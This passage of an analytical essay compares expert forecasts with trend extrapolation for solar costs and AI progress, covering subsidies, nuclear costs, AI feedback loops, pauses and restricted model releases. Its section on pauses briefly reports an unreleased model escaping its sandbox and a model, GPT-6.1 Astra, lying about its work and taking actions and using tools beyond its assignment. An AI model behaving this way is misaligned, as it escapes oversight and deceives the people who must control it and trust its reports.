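outcome ÷ forecast = (trend ÷ forecast) × (outcome ÷ trend)

The table inverts the ratios for falling costs. It uses solar's long-run cost decline of about 10% a year and, for AI revenue, the fastest growth rate that respondents commonly extrapolated, which was threefold a year.

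| Quantity | Forecast | Past trend | Outcome | Error from departing from the trend | Error in the trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost in 2020 of a solar system that cost $100 in 2010 | $77 | $35 | $20 | 2.2-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Revenue of three AI companies, December 2025 | $16 billion | $19.2 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.2-fold | 1.6-fold |
| Longest 50% time horizon, late 2026 (Cotra) | 24 hours | 20 hours | About 40 hours | None | 2-fold |

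Following the trend would have removed more than half of the solar modellers' error, on a logarithmic scale, but much less of the AI forecasters' error. On revenue, the survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date. Even from the correct figure of $6.4 billion, a forecast of threefold growth would have been far too low, because revenue grew 4.8-fold. Cotra's forecast was more accurate than the long-run trend because she had raised it above that trend.

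However, the split depends on the choice of trend. Extrapolating the faster recent trend in time horizons gives 35 hours by November, and almost all of Cotra's error would then come from forecasting less than that.

The revenue total also hid the faster growth of Anthropic's revenue, which had been rising about tenfold a year, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. At the end of 2024 OpenAI was earning about $5.5 billion a year and Anthropic $0.9 billion. If OpenAI had tripled and Anthropic had grown tenfold, the total would have been $25.5 billion, much closer to the result. This is the wind-farm problem in reverse, because a total grows faster as its fast-growing part becomes a larger share of it. But it is easy to find the right way to divide a total after the fact, and few people would have bet on even a third year of tenfold growth.

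Forecasters of the Olympiad gold medal had no comparable curve to extrapolate. Someone in 2022 could have plotted scores on easier mathematics tests, but would still have had to guess which score corresponded to a gold medal.

### Why experts get it wrong

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a recently seen number. It is the easiest explanation to test, because researchers can correct the number and see how much of the error goes away. Outdated starting costs account for most of the pessimism in recent solar scenarios. In the 2025 survey, an outdated starting figure explains some of the revenue error. But some respondents also started from an old, low SWE-bench score, and the median SWE-bench forecast was still too high.

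There is only anecdotal evidence that experts fear seeming extreme. The energy researcher Ajay Gambhir described this fear in forecasts of solar costs. Cotra gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026, and several forecasters told her this seemed high, including some who are usually more bullish than she is. After Opus 4.6, she again thought 10% was about right. Social pressure can also encourage bold forecasts, since an AI executive who predicts slow progress may disappoint investors. If social pressure does affect forecasts, anonymous ones should be bolder than signed ones in a cautious profession and more modest in an excitable one.

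Experts in both fields often give ranges that are too narrow. This makes ordinary errors look like shocks, but it can't explain why forecasts tend to err in one direction. *Stochastic population forecasts based on conditional expert opinions* reviews evidence that experts understate uncertainty, particularly when recent trends have been stable. Feedback seems to help. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* cites weather forecasters, who are well calibrated and learn very quickly whether they were right. Someone who forecasts AGI for 2050 doesn't get that quick feedback.

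Knowing a lot about a case can also mislead. *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* found that experts were more overconfident about studies they knew better, and in general did no better than trainees. This is probably because experts concentrate on the details of a case and neglect how similar cases turned out. The Cybench respondents who described hard tasks but did not look at past scores made this mistake. The energy modellers who thought about what might limit solar power while its costs kept falling made a similar one.

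The same habit can make forecasts too optimistic if the details are exciting. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviews 40 technologies that MIT's *Technology Review* had picked as breakthroughs. Only four had passed $10 billion in sales 10 to 15 years later, although some of the others may need more time. The paper suggests that nobody had held the magazine to account for its earlier picks.

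### Better questions for experts

Experts are still useful because they can account for things a trend doesn't reflect, such as a law that a parliament is about to pass. But the person who understands a technology best may know little about regulation or markets.

Hybrid elicitation is meant to fix this by combining, over several rounds, the judgements of technical specialists with those of people who study policy and how technologies spread. In a pilot study, forecasters who received briefings on policy, economic and social factors gave wider ranges than those who received none. This is encouraging because experts' ranges are usually too narrow, but the pilot did not establish that the forecasts became more accurate. The method seems best suited to questions such as when driverless cars will be common, where the carmakers' engineers were only one of the groups that mattered.

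Another approach, which Sievert and colleagues used for energy, is to ask specialists about a technology's characteristics and estimate its future cost from historical data. Asking experts about future costs directly can go wrong, as it may have for geothermal power. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* finds that costs have risen as the industry grew, and contrasts this with a 2024 IEA report, which asked experts and projected cost reductions of up to 80% by 2035. The IEA is known for its cautious solar forecasts, but it may have been far too optimistic about geothermal power. New drilling methods could still bring costs down that much, but the paper considers rapid global declines unlikely.

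For AI, specialists could rate tasks by whether a computer can check the answer, how long it takes to find out whether the work was good, and how much the job varies between customers. A forecaster could then look up how fast AI had improved on tasks with similar ratings. This method, which nobody appears to have tested, would use specialists' knowledge of the work without asking them to guess a date, although their ratings could still be wrong.

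### Where judgement and extrapolation differ now

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports when its panel expects AGI. To qualify, a commercially available system would have to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The milestone counts as reached only once most of the panel agrees that such a system exists.

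The median specialist gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the specialists' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median date was 2047. Including the specialists' 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century lowers their chance of AGI by 2050 from 50% to 40%, and moves the date at which it becomes more likely than not to the late 2050s.

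Forecasters who extrapolate get much earlier dates, though for a narrower milestone. The AI Futures Project estimates when AI companies would rather lose their human programmers than their coding AI. Its simplest method uses the uplift, which is how many times faster programmers work with AI than without it, and assumes that the part of the uplift above 1 doubles at a steady rate:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1)]

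Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the researchers, puts the current uplift at 2, the uplift needed at 20 and the doubling time at five months. That gives a date of about May 2028, 21 months after August 2026. The date depends heavily on the current uplift, which nobody knows well. An internal survey at Anthropic put it at 4, which would bring the date forward to autumn 2027. METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study, probably an underestimate, and even 1.2 would delay the date to spring 2029. All of these dates assume that development goes as fast as technically possible.

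The extrapolators also use judgement. Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague, earlier moved his forecast for a similar milestone from the model's date of December 2028 to 2030, to allow for mistakes in the model. He now thinks the later date looks better. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023–2026* (2026) shows that both men moved their AGI dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Forecasts that move back and forth this much within two years depend heavily on the latest evidence.

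Most of the gap between 2050 and 2028 may come from the difference between replacing programmers and replacing nearly every office worker. One question in the June survey allows a fairer comparison, because METR regularly measures the outcome. It asked the panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon, which was 1.5 hours in April. The median specialist expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, almost exactly what a seven-month doubling time gives, counting from the survey date.

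However, the same specialists' median forecast for when the horizon would reach eight hours was 2030. If the horizon kept doubling every seven months, it would grow from 3.4 hours to eight in less than nine months, reaching eight hours in autumn 2027. A date of 2030 implies that the doubling time will suddenly lengthen to around three years. Superforecasters said 2028, which implies a milder slowdown. Both groups seem to have followed the trend for the current year and then expected it to weaken, much as the energy modellers did.

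The near-term forecast already looks too slow. In May, before the survey closed, METR measured an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. If the ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is the same for November's leading model as it was for Opus 4.5, the leading model's 80% horizon is now about six hours. From there, even the slower trend would reach eight hours in early 2027.

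## How policy and investment change the trend being forecast

Anyone who extends a trend assumes that investors, companies and governments will keep reacting to it as they have so far. This is the fifth premise of the argument from clean energy, and people rarely state it. It held for solar power because governments kept paying for panels through the many years when panels were too expensive to compete.

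### How subsidies built the solar trend

In April 2000, a German law required grid companies to buy solar power at a guaranteed price, called a feed-in tariff, for 20 years. The price started at about 51 euro cents per kilowatt-hour, several times what ordinary electricity cost, and consumers paid for it through a surcharge on their bills. In 2004 Germany raised the rate for small rooftop systems to 57 cents and removed the limit on how much solar capacity could qualify. Germany's solar capacity grew from about 0.1 gigawatts in 2000 to about 18 in 2010, when the world had roughly 40.

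Sales on that scale paid for new factories, which made panels cheaper, and cheaper panels needed less support. By January 2013, the owner of a new rooftop system received 17 cents per kilowatt-hour, 70% less than in 2004. But the total cost of support rose because many people had installed panels under the older, higher rates. The surcharge for all renewables went from about 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to more than 5 in 2013. Germany cut its support, and new installations fell from about 7.5 gigawatts a year to less than 2 in 2014.

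The global trend continued because China took over, first in making solar panels and then in installing them. Chinese companies made hardly any panels in 2000, about half of the world's panels by 2010, and roughly four-fifths by 2021, after investing more than $50 billion in factories in a decade. State banks and local governments helped finance the factories. China introduced its own national feed-in tariff in 2011, and its yearly installations grew from less than 1 gigawatt in 2010 to 53 gigawatts in 2017.

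Wright's law gives a rough estimate of the subsidies' effect on panel costs. World solar capacity doubled almost five times between 2000 and 2010. Without Germany's 18 gigawatts, with everything else unchanged, there would have been 0.9 fewer doublings, and at a learning rate of 20% panels would have cost about 21% more in 2010. But most of the other demand depended on subsidies too. If capacity had grown by only 15% a year, through unsubsidised uses such as power for remote buildings, panels would have cost nearly 90% more. Both estimates are probably too high, since some of the cost decline would have happened without extra production.

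Nobody could have predicted these policies from the cost data of 2000. Forecasters who extended the trend did not foresee them either, but their method worked because one source or another kept providing support.

Policy can also push prices in different directions over different periods. China abruptly cut its solar subsidies in May 2018, and its installations fell to 44 gigawatts that year and 30 the next. Panel prices dropped by at least a quarter within months because manufacturers had more panels than they could sell. Over longer periods, Wright's law implies that weaker demand slows the fall in costs.

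### Nuclear power and the dispute over regulation

Nuclear power is the main energy technology whose costs rose as countries built more of it. Way and colleagues note that nuclear capacity in the 1970s grew about as fast as solar, wind and batteries have recently, so rapid deployment did not guarantee lower costs.

The first American nuclear reactors got cheaper quickly, partly because manufacturers sold about a dozen plants at fixed prices and lost money on them to win customers. A forecaster in the mid-1960s might have expected costs to keep falling, as solar's later did. Instead, construction costs more than doubled during the 1970s after adjusting for inflation, and reactors finished in the 1980s cost several times as much as those started in the late 1960s.

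People who blame regulation point out that American safety requirements multiplied in the 1970s and tightened again after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Utilities had to redesign half-built plants and pay interest while construction was halted. In a 2016 study of seven countries, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus found that costs in South Korea, which built similar reactors one after another, had roughly halved since the early 1970s. If they are right, rising costs were not inherent in the technology.

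Jonathan Koomey, Nathan Hultman and Arnulf Grubler replied that the South Korean figures came from the industry and had no independent audit. They also objected that the study left out interest during construction, which grows when projects are delayed. Even in France, where one state-owned utility built standard designs under fairly stable rules, costs rose, though by less than in America.

In a 2020 study, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues examined why American nuclear plants became more expensive to build. They found that spending outside the reactor hardware, such as on engineering and supervision, accounted for more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. Safety rules explained only part of the increase in the cost of containment buildings. This is evidence that regulation wasn't the only cause, but it doesn't show how much regulation contributed, because some of the extra engineers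 and supervisors were there to satisfy regulators.

Regulation probably explains a substantial share of the American cost increase, and poor construction management and changing designs probably explain much of the rest. The increase matters to forecasters because the technology had falling costs and enthusiastic government support, yet became more expensive within a decade.

### Feedbacks in AI

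Some reactions to AI progress speed it up and others slow it down.

| Feedback | Direction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Along the trend | Quarterly spending on AI chips rose from $4 billion to $60 billion between 2023 and 2025 |
| State support | Along | The US set aside $39 billion in grants for chip factories in 2022 |
| AI that does AI research | Along | The loop sustained itself in 49% of one model's simulations |
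| Export controls | Mostly against | The US has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 |
| Power and chip limits | Against | The largest data centres take about two years to build |
| Safety rules and pauses | Against | Anthropic delayed a training run by at least six weeks |

Investment is AI's closest equivalent to the solar subsidies. Better models attract customers and investors, whose money pays for the next models. This funding is less secure than a 20-year guaranteed price, because investors can withdraw much more quickly than the German government could.

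Governments support AI partly because they see it as a contest. The United States has offered grants, and China set up a third national chip fund in 2024 with about $47 billion. Rivalry makes this support harder to withdraw, and if one country does withdraw it, another's support can sustain growth, as Chinese subsidies did for solar after Germany cut its own.

Export controls come from the same rivalry, but their effect on the trend is harder to predict. They make it more expensive for Chinese companies to train large models, but they also encouraged those companies to economise. DeepSeek trained one of its main models on a chip that Nvidia had slowed down to comply with the American rules, and designed its software around the chip's weaker connections. DeepSeek then helped push down prices everywhere. The controls also change quickly. In April 2025 the US stopped Nvidia from selling its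 H20 chip to China without a licence, and by August it had agreed to allow the sales in return for 15% of the revenue.

Physical limits can slow AI even if no government intends it. Apart from the chip shortage of 2026, the most obvious limit is electricity. If a training run needs 200 megawatts today and the requirement doubles every year, it will need 6.4 gigawatts in five years, about as much as six large nuclear reactors produce. A company can spread the work over several sites, but it still has to secure the full amount of power.

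### AI that speeds up AI research

Unlike solar panels, AI systems help develop their successors by writing code and running experiments for the companies that build them. Tadepalli works out when this feedback loop could sustain an acceleration in AI progress with a fixed number of chips and human researchers.

Two kinds of progress matter in Tadepalli's model. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research AI does with each unit of computation on those tasks. If AI becomes more efficient but can't learn the remaining tasks, people hold up the work. With unlimited AI labour, the most research that a company could do is:

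maximum research = human researchers × (1 − share automated)^(−1 / (1 − σ))

σ measures how well more of one research task makes up for less of another, and Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. At that value, automating half of the tasks could multiply research by at most about 6, and automating 90% by at most about 370. But if AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the company has to spread the same chips over more work and never gets near these maximums.

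Acceleration is therefore self-sustaining only if the effective AI workforce and the maximum both more than double each time cumulative research doubles. Tadepalli calls the number of doublings per doubling of research the returns, so both returns must exceed 1. The central estimate is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52).

Efficiency returns of 1 equal a learning rate of 50%, since halving the computation needed for a task lets the same chips do twice as much work. Tadepalli's learning rate of 52% for AI research is just above that. Solar's learning rate of 20% gives returns of only 0.32. Solar could not have sustained its pace on a fixed budget, because each doubling of production let the same money buy only 1.25 times as many panels.

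In the model's long run, each doubling of cumulative research multiplies the growth rate of AI technology by 2^(r − 1), where r is the smaller of the two returns. The growth rate rises by 5% per doubling if r is 1.07 and falls by 32% if r is 0.45. With fixed inputs, exponential growth stays steady only if r is exactly 1, so AI research could raise or lower the growth rate once companies stop adding people and chips.

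The acceleration sustained itself in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of them. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress accelerated indefinitely, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The 49% figure therefore mostly reflects how little anyone knows about efficiency, and it does not predict any dates.

The model also leaves out the computation that companies need for training and experiments, which could delay research even if AI could do every task. And it estimates capability from METR's time horizons, which may overstate how much real research AI can do. The central estimate would stay above 1 if capability were somewhat overstated, but a small downward revision to efficiency would put it below 1.

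### Pauses and shelved models

In 2026 AI companies began to slow themselves down. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. In September the company dropped GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished model it had planned to release in October.

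*OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that, in testing, the model was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and that it used outside tools and took actions beyond its assignment without asking. OpenAI had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, an improvement that a trend line would have recorded, but these problems kept it off the market. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so customers waited only weeks for a better model.

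Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company had put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the main purpose was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and no security incident prompted the delay. A commenter under the post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have used the time for later stages of training anyway, which outsiders can't easily rule out.

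Even a genuine delay may hardly affect the trend. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives estimates from the AI Futures Project's model for this delay and for waiting periods, during which a company is not allowed to use a new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will try a 14-day waiting period, and Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days.

| Measure | Median delay |
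|---|---|
| One pretraining run delayed by six weeks | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks for nearly all office work |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period for each new model | About 2 months for AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all office work |

The pretraining delay sets AI progress back only slightly because Anthropic's researchers keep working and can use what they learn when training starts in January. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this setback, but even several times the estimate would be under two weeks. A waiting period causes a larger setback because it applies to every new model and slows the feedback loop between AI and AI research.

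Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. Their results are similar to Lifland's, but they used the same model, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Both delays are shorter than the year or two that Amodei had hoped pacing would gain. Gould and Bostock attribute the short delays to companies continuing their research with the best AI model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one.

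A six-week delay matters more to one company's position against its rivals than to the trend. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But if time horizons double every 3.6 months, delaying the trend by two or three days lowers the horizon on any given date by less than 2%. Even if the trend slipped by the full six weeks, the horizon would be about 23% lower, which is far less than the uncertainty in METR's recent measurements.

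Legislation could have a much larger effect. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place, according to their official summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. People who broke the law could be imprisoned for up to 20 years, and companies could be dissolved. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

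The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that merely match human performance across a broad range of tasks, which is close to what many forecasters mean by AGI. If the bill passed, the predicted capability would trigger a ban, so it would no longer make sense to extend the trend to that point for companies that obey American law.

### Capabilities without a public price

Safety decisions also affect which models appear in price data. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which Quartz (2026) described as an unreleased model that could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic offered it only to selected organisations, which would use it to secure their software under its Project Glasswing programme.

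Anthropic charged participants $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens for the model, after giving them up to $100 million in free credits. Nobody else could buy it. Anthropic released a model of the same class for general use in June, so the capability appeared in an index of public prices about two months after it existed. Even then, safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, and the most dangerous abilities remained unavailable to general users.

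The price for approved users fell quickly. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.1* lists that later version at $10 and $50, the same as its public counterpart, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a starting price of $8 and $40 for the version released in November. The price therefore fell 68% in about seven months, a rate of sevenfold a year, while the models also improved. These are prices per token for a small group of customers, so they don't show how the cost of finding a software flaw changed. But an index that began with the public version would have missed the largest price cut.

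Restricted release makes public data lag behind what companies have built, and the size of the lag depends on their safety decisions. If companies restrict models for longer, progress will seem to slow even if development hasn't. If they later release several restricted models together, progress will seem to jump. Forecasters can use the public data unadjusted to predict prices for ordinary buyers, but to predict when a dangerous capability will exist, they need announcements, restricted price lists and tests of unreleased models.

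### Forecasts that change their own outcome

People can react to a forecast in ways that help it come true or prevent it from coming true. Moore's law, in its original form about the number of transistors on a chip, was partly self-fulfilling. From the 1990s, chip companies and their suppliers published shared roadmaps that set out what each generation of chips needed, and companies expected to lose customers if they fell behind the schedule.

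Pessimistic forecasts can be self-fulfilling too. If governments had believed that solar power would stay expensive, they might have stopped subsidising it, and it would have stayed expensive for longer. Modellers could then have cited the high prices as proof that they were right.

Forecasts of rapid AI progress can speed that progress up or slow it down. They attract investment, which buys the chips that progress depends on, but they also alarm people. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which predicted that companies might soon automate AI research and asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow it down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) cited the speed of recent progress as a reason to slow the improvement of AI models.

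So far, responses to the forecasts have done little to make them wrong. The reason, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), is that each company might prefer that everyone slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others. Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), still calls a full pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. President Donald Trump has also resisted calls for more oversight. This could change suddenly, though, because a serious accident might persuade governments to impose a slowdown on all companies.

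Self-defeating forecasts are also hard to score. Suppose a forecaster predicts a dangerous capability by 2028, a government responds with a two-year pause, and the capability arrives in 2030. The date was wrong, but the forecast may have been right about when the capability would have arrived without the pause, and it may even have been useful because it prompted the pause. Someone who judges it only by the date would predict slower progress next time, which would be a mistake if no pause followed.

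### Forecasts for a stated policy path

Forecasters do better to make a separate conditional forecast for each plausible policy path. The following example starts from a 50% time horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months and assumes a pause stops frontier progress completely.

| Policy over the next year | Longest time horizon after a year |
|---|---|
| No new limits | About 400 hours |
| Six-week pause | About 310 hours |
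| Six-month pause | About 130 hours |
| Year-long pause | 40 hours |

If a forecaster gives an 80% chance to no limits and a 20% chance to a year-long pause, publishing the horizon and probability for each scenario is more useful than publishing the average of 330 hours, which neither scenario would produce. A reader who knows more about Congress than about AI can then change the probabilities and keep the horizons.

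The formula a forecaster chooses determines whether the forecast can reflect policy. A subsidy or a pause changes a Wright's law forecast because it changes production, but it does not change a forecast from the generalised Moore's law.

A forecast can state its policy assumptions and still be inaccurate, as the IEA's solar scenarios were. The IEA's central scenario assumed that governments would renew existing policies when they expired. *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* finds that, in the 2017 outlook, renewing policies instead of letting them lapse almost doubled yearly installations by 2040, and stronger climate policies roughly doubled them again. The IEA seems to have treated policy as the main cause of growth and neglected how production lowers costs. Even if the world had kept installing only 100 gigawatts a year from 2018, capacity would have grown about fivefold in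 twenty years. At the historical learning rate, that growth would have made panels 40–49% cheaper, so they would have sold without stronger policies.

If nobody pauses AI development, nobody can score a conditional forecast of what a pause would do. Forecasters can reduce this problem by publishing their formula, so that others can enter the policy that actually occurred. Researchers backtested Wright's law in a similar way, by entering actual production.

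Governments are most likely to impose a pause when AI is advancing quickly or has just caused harm. A forecaster might therefore be right to expect AI to have longer time horizons if Congress passes a pause than if it doesn't, even though the pause itself slows progress. To estimate the effect of a pause, the forecaster has to compare two paths that are the same until the day it starts.

### Trends that outlast wars and recessions

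Defenders of extrapolation reply that long trends already include this kind of disruption. The cost of computing has fallen since the 1940s despite wars, recessions and the collapse of technology shares in 2000. Solar costs kept falling after the financial crisis, American and European tariffs on Chinese panels, and subsidy cuts in Germany and, in 2018, in China. A forecaster who had predicted slower declines after each of these events would usually have been less accurate.

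The reply holds when the disruption is temporary or when someone else can take over. Solar continued after Germany's retreat because China was ready to expand. Likewise, if one AI company delays a model by six weeks, its competitors continue, and the company can catch up. The long record also gives some idea of how large ordinary disruptions are, although the records of AI prices and time horizons are too short to include many.

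The case for expecting a trend to continue is weaker when a policy targets the trend itself and covers everyone who could continue it. No government tried to stop solar panels from getting cheaper, but some imposed much stricter requirements on nuclear plants. American nuclear costs never returned to their earlier path, though people dispute how much the requirements contributed to this. Lists of long-lasting trends also leave out the ones that broke, such as the early fall in nuclear costs.

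How far the reply applies to AI depends on what is being forecast. New laws should have fairly little effect on the price of an ability AI already has, because thousands of companies and individuals have copies of open-weight models and can keep making them cheaper to run. But the most capable models come from a handful of companies, most of them American, that rely on the same few chip suppliers, so one national law could slow most of them at once. China could then take over, as it did with solar panels, unless it had agreed to the same limits.
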